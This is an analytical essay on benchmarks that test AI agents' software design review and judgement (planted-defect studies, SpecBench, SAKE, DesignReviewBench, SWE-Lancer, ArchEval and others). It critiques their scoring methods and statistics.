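Researchers can seed a document with defects and test whether an agent finds them, instead of relying on what reviewers happened to say. They know these defects exist and can decide what information a reviewer needs to detect them.

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, did this with 47 public design documents. In this model, which Google has turned into a plugin for coding agents, one agent (the elephant) develops a design with a person over a long conversation. Fresh agents (the goldfish) then review the document without seeing that conversation. Farrag wanted to know what the goldfish miss as a result.

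A language model planted nine defects in each document, three of each kind:

- In an omitted decision, the document leaves out something that the developer and the agent had agreed. For example, a design requires event logging but no longer mentions that tests must not write to the disk.
- In a conflict with an agreement, the document is clear but wrong. The developer asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the design specifies five minutes.
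- A visible defect can be found in the document alone. One design claims that the program emits ten events and then lists twelve.

For each document, another session wrote a conversation of about 2,000 words that included the original agreements. Farrag then had the same model, a version of Claude Opus, review every document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

| Kind of defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
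|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Conflict with an agreement | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |

Farrag had thrown out every conflict that a trial reviewer could detect from the document alone, so the 0.2 percent only confirms that the filter worked and isn't a finding about the model. Farrag did not filter the omitted decisions this way, so the 62 percent is more informative. A reader who has never heard of a decision can often tell that something is missing, because the part of the design that needs it is still there. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the reviewer without the conversation found 79 every time, 19 some of the time and 43 never.

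The maintainers who reviewed the proposals in SpecBench knew things that weren't in them. The agent can read earlier RFCs, but it has no access to meetings or private conversations. It could only guess at concerns that came from these. Nobody has estimated how many concerns in the gold set did, so the highest score an agent could fairly be expected to reach is unknown.

Farrag also tested Google's plugin, which reviews a document in five stages. Given only the document, the plugin found 44.9 percent of all the planted defects and took five times as long as a single review by the same model, which found 50.4 percent. Both figures look low because a third of the defects were nearly impossible to find without the conversation. The plugin also produces a fresh reader's paraphrase of the design, which isn't scored but can show the developer whether the text is understandable.

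Planting defects doesn't establish which of a reviewer's other findings are false alarms. The single reviewer reported 23 findings per document on average, and about 18 of them matched no planted defect. Farrag doesn't judge whether the unmatched findings were correct. Some probably describe real flaws, since these were real design documents.

### Checking the judges

Farrag, like Hamblin and colleagues, used language models to judge whether a finding matched a defect, but also measured how often these judges were wrong. The three judges came from different model families. A model from a fourth family wrote 3,384 test findings that correctly described planted defects, and the judges recognised 3,362 of them, or 99.35 percent. Farrag also invented six sham defects for each document and had the judges check whether the reviews had reported them. The judges wrongly found a match in 26 of 2,256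 cases, or 1.15 percent.

These two error rates make it possible to correct a score. Let t be the true share of defects that a reviewer found. The judges credit a share s of the defects the reviewer found, and wrongly credit a share f of those the reviewer missed. The observed share p is therefore:

p = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives:

t = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

The judges are accurate enough that correcting for their errors hardly changes the result. For omitted decisions, the reviewer with only the document had an observed share of 0.624. Using the overall error rates, the corrected share is (0.624 − 0.0115) ÷ (0.9935 − 0.0115), which also rounds to 0.624. Farrag instead calculates the correction separately for each kind of defect and each reviewer.

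Judge error could matter more for SpecBench. If we treat its 44.4 percent as a simple share, judges who recognised only 80 percent of true matches and accepted 5 percent of false ones would imply that the agent really found (0.444 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 53 percent, of the concerns. More lenient judges, who recognised 95 percent of true matches but also accepted 15 percent of false ones, would imply a true figure of 37 percent. These error rates are invented, because Hamblin and colleagues measure how often their judges agree with each other, not how often they are right. Shams would be easy to add by asking the judges whether a review of one Kubernetes proposal contains concerns from another.

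The correction assumes that the judges are as accurate on a reviewer's own findings as on the test findings. This is doubtful because a test finding states the defect clearly, while a reviewer's finding may identify only part of it, as GPT-5.4's did on the timeout. Farrag had no independent human labels to check this assumption.

Longer reports also make accidental matches more likely. The judges credited 11 of 282 shams when they read only the plugin's final reports, and 24 when they also read the reports from the separate stages. This is a good reason for SpecBench to limit the number of findings.

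SpecBench's judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, come from the same families as some of the agents they grade, and Farrag cites research showing that models can favour their own output. Each judge votes twice, and a match needs three of the four votes, which offers some protection because neither model can approve a match alone. But either can block one by voting against it twice, and the Gemini agents have no judge from their own family. Hamblin and colleagues plan to use more varied judges and compare them with people.

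### Why planted and historical defects give such different results

Farrag's reviewers did much worse on real defects. Farrag tested them on eleven further documents, each with one defect that developers had later corrected. The reviewer with only the document found four of the eleven defects, the reviewer with a conversation found three, and the plugin found three or five, depending on the model and software that ran it. The conversations did not help here because Farrag based them on the uncorrected documents.

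Four of eleven is 36 percent, compared with 88 percent for planted defects that were visible in the document. With only eleven cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 11 to 69 percent, but its upper end is still well below 88.

The difference probably has several causes. A planted defect is one deliberate change to an otherwise consistent text, so it often leaves a contradiction nearby. Models from the same family planted the defects and looked for them, and may treat similar things as defects. The real defects were still in the document when someone committed it, so the easiest ones to find may already have been removed. Developers may have discovered some of the real defects only by building or using the software, in which case no reader of the document could be expected to find them.

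Recall was lower still in the study by Yang and colleagues, where Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code recovered between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the concerns that people had raised about instruction files. SpecBench also measures recall against human comments on a prose document, and its best agent reached 44.4 percent.

The procedures were very different, though. Yang and colleagues used each tool's standard review command, which doesn't ask for a set number of findings, and almost a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters. Human judges accepted a match only if they could quote a passage that raised the same concern. Many concerns also depended on what the maintainers wanted, such as whether a rule was worth having. The same model could plausibly score much lower under these conditions than under SpecBench's.

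## Other tests of design judgement that need no code

In SpecBench, an agent lists flaws in a proposal. Other benchmarks that need no code require a different kind of answer, such as a set of discussion comments, a choice among four options, or a verdict on whether a change fits a project's design. The kind of answer largely determines how researchers can grade it, and therefore what a high score means.

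### Reconstructing a discussion

Developers often discuss an issue for days before anyone changes the code. *Think Before You Code* (Mehra, 2026) tests whether a model can produce such a discussion by itself. The model gets the text of a GitHub issue and some relevant code from the project, but none of the comments. It has to "think like a human engineer" and write at least twenty short comments, each labelled with a topic from a fixed list.

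To compare these comments with the ones people wrote, Mehra converts both into records called artifacts. Each artifact has one of 31 types, such as problem statement, constraint, trade-off argument, question or status update. It also has a short summary, at least one tag from a list of 81 (for example "regression" or "docker"), and a few metadata fields that depend on the type. For a trade-off argument, these fields are the options, the grounds for comparison and the preferred option. Suppose a developer writes that a cache would be faster than a second database query but would use too much memory. The options are the cache and the query, the grounds are speed and memory, and the preferred option is the query.

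Three small language models extract the artifacts, and Mehra combines their outputs to reduce bias. Nobody has checked the results by hand, but Mehra plans a smaller set that people will verify.

Seven metrics then compare the two sets of artifacts. Five are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

| Metric | What it compares | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Type F1 | The types that occur in each set | 0.33 |
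| Tag F1 | The tags on types that occur in both | 0.31 |
| Metadata F1 | The metadata values, which must be nearly the same to match | 0.05 |
| Soft metadata F1 | The metadata values, with partial credit for similar wording | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | The summaries, rated by a model trained to judge similarity of meaning | 0.39 |
| BERTScore F1 | The summaries, word by word | 0.86 |
| CodeBERT similarity | The summaries, each converted as a whole into a list of numbers | 0.97 |

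The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven metrics. GPT-5.4's scores total 3.05, for an average of 0.436, the highest among nine models. BERTScore and CodeBERT account for 60 percent of that total, while the stricter metadata score accounts for less than 2 percent, even though the metadata come closest to showing whether the model had the same thought as the developers. If a developer rejects a cache because of its memory use and a model recommends one because of its speed, the two summaries share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their text similarity will probably be high. Without the three text-similarity metrics, Gemini 2.5 Flash would lead with an average of 0.24, and GPT-5.4 would drop into the lower half with 0.21.

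DeepSeek-R1 8B has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, but it came second with a score of 0.422, ahead of GPT-5 (0.411) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.383). The scores probably don't reflect differences in what the models wrote, because three separate measures of wording keep nearly the same proportions for all nine models. BERTScore is about nine-tenths of the CodeBERT score, and BLEURT is about two-fifths of it. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that small models deliberate about software as well as large ones.

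Something else, likely a penalty in the scoring, probably moves all three together. Mehra lowers a model's summary scores if its comments miss types that occur in the human discussion. The ranking may therefore depend mostly on how many types a model covers, and a small model can cover many by writing something about each.

A model that writes one comment of every type also gets a respectable type score. If a discussion contains six of the 31 types, the model's recall is 100 percent and its precision is 19 percent (6 of 31), which gives an F1 of 0.32. The nine models scored between 0.30 and 0.37.

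Mehra also ran the models without any code from the project. Type F1 fell to 0.11 for eight of the nine models and 0.13 for the other, and the CodeBERT scores all fell to between 0.17 and 0.24. Mehra concludes that engineering reasoning depends heavily on facts from the code. That may be true, but the low scores could also come from a fault in the procedure, such as unusable answers to many of the issues. An issue's text usually makes the problem clear, and it would be odd if Claude Opus 4.6 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did equally badly without the code.

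It is also unclear which issues the results cover. The paper's text gives about 1,000 issues from seven repositories, but its table lists 859 issues from ten.

Mehra's "design choice blindness" is the finding closest to design judgement. The models matched people fairly well on problem statements and proposed solutions, but did much worse on trade-off arguments and design decisions. Frequency could explain part of this gap. Nearly every issue states a problem, so a model that always writes a problem statement will usually be right. If trade-off arguments are rarer, a model that always writes one will often be wrong, even when the argument is good.

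Some of the artifacts are impossible to predict, because the fields for a task assignment include who got the task and those for a status update include how far the work has progressed. A high score would show that a model can anticipate what a project's developers will talk about, but not that its arguments are sound, because the test gives no credit for a better argument than the developers made.

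### Questions with fixed answers

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of comparing texts. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) has 2,154 four-option questions about software architecture, the large-scale structure of a program. Each question was written by one of the three researchers and reviewed by the other two. The questions fall into eight categories based on two standard textbooks.

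One question describes a system that records every financial transaction as an event and keeps a separate database for lookups. After a failure, rebuilding that database from eight billion events takes 14 hours, but the company allows only two, and no history may be lost. The right answer is to save snapshots at intervals and rebuild separate parts in parallel. One wrong answer is to delete all events older than 30 days, which would lose history.

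Grading only requires comparing answer letters. Eleven models scored between 89.3 and 94.2 percent, while guessing would give 25 percent. When neither model saw example questions first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the more expensive Opus 4.6 by three questions out of 2,114, or 0.14 percentage points. Santilli and colleagues advise against choosing a model by its overall score.

Without examples, the models averaged 98 percent on quality attributes, such as availability and security, but 89.5 percent on architectural solutions, where they had to choose a way to achieve those qualities. They also did worse on longer questions about architectural solutions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 94.9 percent of those under 135 words right, but 87.8 percent of those over 266 words. Santilli and colleagues suggest that longer questions bring in more options that are nearly right. But judging by the percentages,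 this category had only about 39 short questions, so a few unusual ones could account for part of the difference.

Santilli and colleagues say that SAKE does not measure open-ended design decisions about a concrete system. They regard a good score as a first filter, since a model that doesn't know the standard solutions is unlikely to give good advice. In the question about transactions, somebody has already noticed that the rebuild is too slow, set out the constraints and written down a workable solution. The reviewers of the gang-scheduling proposal had to do the equivalent themselves.

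The fixed answers can also come from real decisions, as in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, where an agent chooses between competing proposals for a change. In *An empirical study on declined proposals*, Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues (2025) used decisions by the developers of the Go programming language. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, to predict which of 260 design proposals the project would decline.

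From the title and description alone, the model reached an F1 of 0.67. Predicting "declined" every time would have given 0.71, because the project declined 142 of the proposals. But the model was right more often, about 66 percent of the time judging by its precision and recall, compared with 55 percent for the blanket prediction. When it could also read all the comments made before the maintainers signalled a decision, its F1 rose to 0.88, but by then the developers had often made their opinions clear.

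A current model would probably do better, but a correct prediction wouldn't show whether the model had the right reason. Kondo and colleagues found that 19 percent of the declined proposals duplicated an earlier one or asked for something existing tools could already do. A model could recognise many of those without evaluating the design.

### Checking a change against a design

In other benchmarks, the model judges code that somebody else wrote. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents DesignReviewBench, which takes its cases from public reviews of Linux's memory-management code. The agent gets a set of related patches and the kernel's code from the time of the review, and has to list the design trade-offs that the patches raise.

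In one case, a patch has to wipe a large block of memory so that nobody can read the old data. The kernel has two functions for this. One can clear the whole block at once, which is faster, while the other pauses along the way to let other programs run. Both wipe the memory correctly, and the better choice depends on the block's size and the kernel's configuration.

Zhou and colleagues narrowed 6,542 review threads down to 79 trade-offs in 72 sets of patches. They kept a trade-off only if the reviewers had considered at least two real alternatives and the project had then adopted a design that differed from the original patch. Two language models and two people checked each case. The reference answers are therefore well supported, but they leave out every trade-off where the project kept the original design, so an agent that raises one of those loses precision.

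Three LLM judges compare each of the agent's findings with each reference trade-off and give 1 point for an exact match, half a point for a partial match and 0 for a miss. Precision is the average of each finding's best score, and recall is the average of each reference trade-off's best score. In a check of 100 pairs, the judges' scores closely tracked those of two people.

Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reached an F1 of 0.211. Sashiko, a review agent that the Linux Foundation built for the kernel, reached 0.213. Zhou and colleagues' own system, DesignLore, scored 0.259, with a recall of 0.411 and a precision of 0.189.

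The benchmark counts every finding that doesn't match a reference trade-off as an error, and there is only about one reference trade-off per set of patches. An agent that names five real trade-offs will therefore typically get a precision of about 20 percent, so DesignLore's low precision doesn't mean that four-fifths of its findings were wrong.

DesignLore extracts the problems, the options, the arguments for and against each option and the final decisions from 8,382 of the project's older review threads. When it reviews a new patch, it looks up similar cases, plans what to check and then tests each concern against the current code. Zhou and colleagues added these parts to an ordinary coding agent one after another. Access to the old decisions raised the agent's F1 from 0.173 to 0.184, sorting them into categories raised it to 0.192, and planning and checking raised it to 0.259.

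This suggests that precedents are of limited use until the agent checks whether the same conditions still hold. But the extra checking might help even without the history, and the experiment can't rule this out because the agent always had the history when it planned and checked.

DesignLore's best result was an F1 of 0.297, with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash as the underlying model. The same model also helped select the benchmark's cases and was one of the three judges, so its lead over the other models may partly result from those roles.

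Reading code matters much more in DesignReviewBench than in reviewing a proposal. To notice the trade-off about wiping memory, an agent has to find out what both functions do under different configurations, which the patch doesn't explain. A reader of the gang-scheduling proposal could ask, without reading any code, what happens if a Workload is missing. A low score on DesignReviewBench could therefore come from poor design judgement or from difficulty with the kernel's code.

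Some projects keep architectural decision records, short documents that each set out a design decision, the reasons for it and its consequences. A decision might be that all services must store their data in PostgreSQL. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) collected 980 of these records from 109 projects and had language models check whether the code followed them.

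The model gets one decision at a time, along with the five pieces of code that a search program rates as most similar to that decision. It answers "compliant", "not compliant" or "code is insufficient to answer". One model, Marco-o1, gave the first verdict, and three others then said whether they agreed and gave their own. The four models were right on between 83 and 91 percent of the 305 decisions that people checked, although none had more than 15 billion parameters.

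The models had the most trouble with decisions that the code couldn't settle, such as those about costs or how a team works. Marco-o1 recognised only 69 percent of these. Llama 3.1 recognised 92 percent, but when it answered that the code was insufficient, it was right only 58 percent of the time.

The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. The other three models saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own, and the people who checked the results saw the models' reasoning, which could have influenced them. The label "not compliant" also covers decisions that don't appear in the five pieces of code. If a project followed a decision in a file that the search missed, "not compliant" could still count as the right answer.

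Su and colleagues examined 92 model errors, 42 percent of which concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as how to run a program on Kubernetes. They attribute these errors to a lack of specialised knowledge. But they collected files in common programming languages, such as Python and Java, so the configuration files that could have settled some of these questions may have been missing.

A model that did perfectly on this task would be useful for keeping a project consistent. But it would be applying other people's decisions, and it could get full marks without identifying any bad ones.

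### The price of easy grading

The easier these answers are to grade automatically, the less open-ended design judgement they require. A computer can grade SAKE, and the three possible verdicts on a recorded decision are almost as easy to score once people have agreed on the right ones. But both tests supply the question, and much of a design reviewer's work is noticing that there is a question to ask.

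If the model can raise its own points, someone has to judge points that nobody expected. *Think Before You Code* and DesignReviewBench avoid this by giving credit only for points people made in the original discussion. What can earn credit is therefore as fixed as in a multiple-choice test, even though the model writes an open-ended answer.

The same difficulty arises when a model has to produce a whole design. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) introduces R2ABench, in which a model turns a list of requirements into an architecture and the grading draws on reference architectures. Two good architects could meet the same requirements with different structures, so a design can differ from the reference without being worse. According to the paper, architectures from language models in earlier studies still needed expert review.

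A partial solution is to act on the model's advice and test the result. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, a review tool comments freely on a pull request, and a separate coding agent revises the code to address those comments. Tests based on the human reviewers' comments then check the revised code. This avoids having to compare the wording of two reviews, and the review tool itself writes no code.

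But most human comments can't be turned into tests. The researchers started with 1,313 comments and first discarded 718 that were conversational or didn't describe a problem a test could verify. Only 234 remained at the end. The Kubernetes reviewer's question about why gang scheduling needed two switches would probably have been discarded early.

The surviving tests can also be narrow. About 82 percent of them inspect the code's text or structure without running it. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but suggested raising or documenting it. The revised code failed because the test checked for the name of the unlimited field. The human reviewer's solution is arguably better, but a test like this has the same weakness as the SWE-bench tests that require a particular function name.

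Four review tools passed between 20 and 32 percent of the tests and did poorly on comments about design. But two people who read 92 of the tools' comments judged 84 percent of them useful, so the low scores don't mean the advice was bad.

One format avoids the trade-off, but it requires agents to write code. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents design and build complete systems for running language models, and grades the systems on how well they perform. It needs no reference design, because an unusual system gets full credit if it works correctly and is economical to run. Of 33 attempts by 11 models, 22 produced a system that passed verification, and 13 beat the strongest existing system in the comparison. On one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's system achieved 4.87 times the return per dollar of the reference system, which used vLLM.

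This works because the main goal of such a system can be expressed as a number, unlike many of the Kubernetes reviewers' concerns, such as whether users will understand why their pods are waiting. Even for a system that runs language models, a performance test doesn't show whether another engineer could change the design a year later.

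## Whether reasoning about design can be separated from writing code

Agents write no code on SpecBench. Hamblin and colleagues count this as a strength, because they think it isolates abilities other than those SWE-bench emphasizes. They don't spell out the argument, but it probably runs like this:

1. A patch can fail because the agent misread the requirement, chose a poor design or made a mistake in the code, and a failed test doesn't show which.
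2. An agent that writes no code can't fail through faulty coding.
3. So the score on a task without code isolates the agent's reasoning about design.

The claim about failed patches is right about scores. Suppose three agents build gang scheduling, and all three fail a test with a hundred pods. One agent misread the task and let pods start as soon as they fit. Another read the task correctly but had each pod keep its own count of the group, and the counts disagree. The third had a sound design but wrote "more than" where it needed "at least", so the group waits for a pod that doesn't exist. All three get the same score. Researchers can still read the patches, as METR's maintainers did when they gave a reason for each rejection. That takes time, but it doesn't require removing code from the evaluation.

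A failure can also have more than one cause. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) had one small model plan short Python functions and another write them. With the plans, the share of solved problems fell from 78.0 to 75.6 percent. The coder failed 15 problems that it had solved alone. In seven of them, the planner had suggested a library function, and the coder used it without importing it. The suggestion was usable and the coder could do the task, so it's hard to attribute these failures to either one alone.

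An agent can't, almost by definition, fail through code it didn't write. But SpecBench agents still have to read code, and Hamblin and colleagues list understanding of code logic among the requirements. An agent that gets lost in the Kubernetes repository may miss a conflict between the proposal and the existing scheduler, however good its judgement is.

Removing the coding step doesn't isolate reasoning about design, because other causes of failure remain and the new format adds more. On SpecBench, an agent can lose points because no reviewer mentioned the flaw it found, and it can gain points by predicting what reviewers usually say.

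Poor coding doesn't explain an agent's low score on SpecBench. Finding out whether the score also reflects an ability that coding benchmarks miss requires results for the same models on both kinds of task.

### What would show two abilities

If a model passes 80 percent of coding tasks and finds 44 percent of reviewers' concerns, the gap isn't evidence that it is worse at design than at coding, because the two percentages have no common scale. Choosing harder tasks would lower either one.

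Rankings are more informative. If one model is better at coding and another at review, and this holds up on new tasks, a single ability can't explain both results. If training raises one score but not the other, even though the other had room to rise, the two probably depend on different abilities.

Noise can imitate a difference, however. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation one can expect between them is:

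observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

With (invented) reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only 0.59. A correlation can also overstate how closely two abilities are related. Newer models may do better at both coding and design because they are better at most things, just as taller children know more words because they are older. It therefore helps to check whether a single model writes better code on the tasks where it also designs well. SWE-Shield made this kind of comparison and found little link between passing tests and respecting design constraints, but it took both measures from the same patches.

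### Choosing a proposal and fixing the bug

In 2025, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer was an early attempt to test both reasoning about design and writing code. Its tasks come from paid freelance jobs on the expense app Expensify. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* page lists 198 coding tasks and 265 manager tasks. In a coding task, the agent submits a patch, and tests operate the app through a browser to check the fix. In a manager task, the agent reads several proposals that freelancers wrote for the same issue and picks one. It gets credit if its choice matches the original manager's.

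According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, every model in its comparison did better on the manager tasks. That could suggest that models judge solutions better than they write them, but a model can also pick the right proposal by luck. The chance rate follows from the number of proposals per task, which Tan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Manager*, report: 39 tasks have two proposals, 61 have three, 36 have four, 57 have five and 72 have six or more. Random picks would be right at most this often:

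(39/2 + 61/3 + 36/4 + 57/5 + 72/6) ÷ 265 = 27 percent

A random patch would almost never pass a coding task. To compare manager and coding scores more fairly, one can subtract the chance rate from the manager score and divide by one minus the chance rate. This crudely assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. The last column of the table gives the corrected manager scores.

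| Model | Coding tasks | Manager tasks | Manager tasks, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 37.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 20% | 44% | 23% |
| Deep research | 46% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 48.5% | 47.2% | 27% |

After the correction, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 still do better on manager tasks than on coding, but by much less, and deep research does worse. GPT-5 had no advantage on manager tasks even before the correction, and its corrected score is far below its coding score. Guessing also narrows the gaps between models, since it helps the weak ones most. This may partly explain why The Decoder's launch coverage described smaller differences between models on the manager tasks than on coding.

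From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the coding score more than doubled, while the manager score rose by only three points, which is less than the statistical error for 265 tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning about design and writing code were separate abilities. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI used different agent software from Tan and colleagues and, according to Inspect Evals, the dataset has changed since the original paper.

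In a sample of 339 similar decisions, Tan and colleagues found that maintainers mostly gave engineering reasons, such as a lower risk of breaking something (43 percent) or a fix that reached the root cause (20 percent). This is some evidence against the possibility that GPT-5 had simply reached the limit of what anyone can predict about a manager's choice, although in 4 percent of cases maintainers settled a tie by who could deliver sooner.

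GPT-5's score on the manager tasks wasn't the limit, because a much smaller model did better. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maintainers' choices from other paid issues, and its score on the manager tasks rose from 34.7 to 53.2 percent. A model of that size probably codes worse than GPT-5, which would mean that the two models rank differently on choosing and coding. But Tan and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-8B's coding, so that score is missing from the comparison. The training may also have taught the model what these particular managers like, aworry that also applies to SpecBench's reviewers.

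### Written designs and GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 kernel tasks with expert solutions. Each model wrote a kernel, with up to 350 turns to compile, time and revise its work. In a separate run, it wrote a design without any code, and an LLM judge scored the design from 0 to 100 against criteria taken from the expert's solution. In another run, the model received the expert's design, but not the expert's code, and wrote the kernel again.

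One task comes from an optimizer, a program that updates a model during training. The optimizer applies five successive updates to a wide matrix of 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. The obvious program rewrites the whole matrix each time. The expert instead combines the updates in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, then applies the combination to the wide matrix. The result would be the same in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors build up, so the expert combines and applies the first two updates, then does the same for the other three.

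The next table gives speeds relative to the first correct kernel by Anthropic's Fable 5. A failed task counts as half that speed.

| Model | Written design | Speed without the expert's design | Speed with the expert's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
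| Expert's own kernels | – | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Models that scored higher on their written designs generally wrote faster kernels. The rank correlation between the design scores and the unaided speeds is 0.8, but with only five models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The two OpenAI models are the clearest exception. Their designs scored almost the same, but Astra's kernels ran twice as fast as Sol's.

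This could mean that Astra is much better at turning a design into code. But in the kernel runs it was also able to time its code and change the design when an idea was slow. The design run allowed as many turns, but Astra couldn't use code to test its ideas. The design score may also miss some of the difference, because it uses the expert's criteria and may give little credit to an idea that improves on the expert's. Astra's written designs got only 73 points, although its unaided kernels were already faster than the expert's.

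Supplying the expert's design is a more direct test. If the models had lacked only a good design, they should all have reached about the same speed. Every model improved, and the share of correct kernels rose from 93.1 to 98.5 percent, but the final speeds still ranged from 1.34 to 3.33. The two models with the weakest written designs gained the least, by 14 and 19 percent, while Opus gained 67 percent. So a shortage of ideas can't be the main thing holding the weaker models back.

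The expert's design has three levels: the mathematical idea, the plan for moving data, and low-level techniques for running the kernel efficiently, which could reasonably be called coding knowledge rather than design. Li and colleagues added these levels one at a time for the three strongest models. The mathematical idea helped most on average, but for Sol and Opus the low-level techniques added more than the plan for moving data.

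Li and colleagues scored the design and the kernel for each task, so they could use the scores to check whether a model's better designs go with its faster kernels. But they report only averages per model, and they describe the match between design scores and speed as approximate.

### Predicting how a design will perform

Engineers often learn about a design by building a prototype and running it. If that is part of design, a test without code removes one of the main sources of information for design reasoning, so it doesn't isolate that reasoning.

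*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. Eight chips connected in a ring each hold some numbers, and all of them need the total. GPT-5.5 first ran the standard method in a simulator, where it took 15,775 cycles. It then tried a method with fewer steps, which seemed sensible on paper but took 64,772 cycles because the data had to travel much further around the ring. GPT-5.5 returned to the standard method, split the data into smaller pieces, and reduced the time to 10,188 cycles.

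Wang and colleagues gave four agents 20 design tasks. When the agents received repeated simulator results, their designs averaged between 1.00 and 1.75 times the performance of a reference design, and Gemma 4 31B was level with GPT-5.5. Without a simulator, GPT-5.5 still averaged 1.21, but the other three agents, including Gemma, fell to between 0.45 and 0.72.

The agents also had to predict how their designs would perform before anyone simulated them. The median error ranged from 81 to 99 percent across agents. The measured result fell inside the agent's uncertainty range in at most 22 percent of cases, and most predictions were too optimistic. For one memory controller, GPT-5.5 predicted 8 percent more bandwidth than the reference design, but the simulator measured 13 percent less. Of the 80 designs submitted without a simulator, 56 ran and met all the constraints, but 31 of those performed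 worse than the reference.

These results come from one attempt per task. GPT-5.5 also ran in different agent software from the others, which may account for some of its lead. Better models than these four are now available. Some ArchEval tasks required agents to submit program code even when they had no simulator, so ArchEval tests what happens when agents can't run a design, which is a different restriction from SpecBench's.

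SpecBench agents can't run the proposed feature either, because it doesn't exist yet. Some review questions, such as whether searching for pods by label will be too slow in a large cluster, depend on the kind of prediction that ArchEval's agents got wrong. A reviewer who can't measure how a design performs can approve one that seems good but works badly.

People who write specifications for benchmarks seem to agree that reading a specification isn't enough to check it. *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes tasks that language models first reviewed by reading them. Coding agents then tried to build the programs, and a reviewer examined each failure to see whether the program broke a stated requirement or the test was wrong to reject it.

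The best reply is that reviewers are supposed to work before there is anything to run, since changing a document takes less work than changing a program. Reading can also uncover many problems. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly compared the specification for a planned change with the existing code, a program of 717,000 lines. Over 14 rounds it made about 85 corrections, and the list of affected files grew from 110 to 160. There was no comparison group, and some of the counts are estimates, but an agent that had started coding from the first draft would have worked from a list missing at least 50 files.

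Judgement at this early stage is therefore worth testing by itself, though it is only part of design. The Kubernetes reviewers may also have had an advantage that agents lack. Gang scheduling already existed outside the standard scheduler, so some of their questions may have come from experience with running systems.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

SpecBench doesn't yet require agents to repair the flaws they find. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests finding a gap separately from working out how to close it. The benchmark uses descriptions of research methods that lack a detail needed to program them. For example, a description might call for a comparison with a model of the same size without specifying whether size means all parameters or only those active at one time. Of the 660 cases, 163 come from real problems people had when trying to reproduce published work.

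GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, scored 9.6 percent at finding the real gaps. This understates its ability, because an answer also had to put the gap into the right two categories from a fixed list. On a sample of 50 cases, dropping this requirement raised the score from 10 to 40 percent. When Ma and colleagues told Sol what the gap was, it asked a question that would settle the matter, or named the right place to look, in 80.6 percent of cases. On the same task without being told the gap, it succeeded in 13.6 percent of cases, which is a fairer comparison than the 9.6 percent.

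The two skills also rank the models differently. Kimi K3 was third at finding gaps but eleventh at asking about them, while DeepSeek-R1 was last at finding them and fifth at asking. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation is only 0.33. Noise could explain much of this difference, because most models found fewer than 7 percent of the gaps and a few cases therefore decide many of the ranks. The difference is still a reason not to treat a score for finding flaws as a score for dealing with them.

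Finding what is missing seems to be the harder part when the answer already exists. Human judges rated 98 percent of Sol's rewritten descriptions ready to program when it had the missing information, compared with 14 percent when it didn't. In a design proposal, the answer often doesn't exist yet. The Kubernetes maintainers, for instance, needed a separate proposal to settle when a group may evict running pods. A model could easily raise that question without being able to answer it.

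Tan and colleagues found a similar gap between choosing a plan and improving one. Three models each proposed a fix for every SWE-Lancer coding task, the trained 8B model picked the best proposal, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the code. Gemini solved 96 of the 198 tasks with no proposal and 92 when it followed the chosen proposal as written. It solved 110 when the 8B model first rewrote the chosen proposal, correcting errors and borrowing from the other two.

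### Whether better review leads to better code

The rewritten proposals in that experiment are also the best evidence that judgement before coding improves the code. Gemini solved only 97 tasks when the untrained Qwen3-8B compared and rewrote the same proposals, so the extra steps alone did little. With the trained Qwen3-8B and everything else unchanged, Gemini solved 110. But a better score for choosing proposals didn't mean better code when the trained model was compared with GPT-5. Gemini also solved 110 tasks with GPT-5 in the same role, although GPT-5 was nine points worse at choosing proposals without access to the code.

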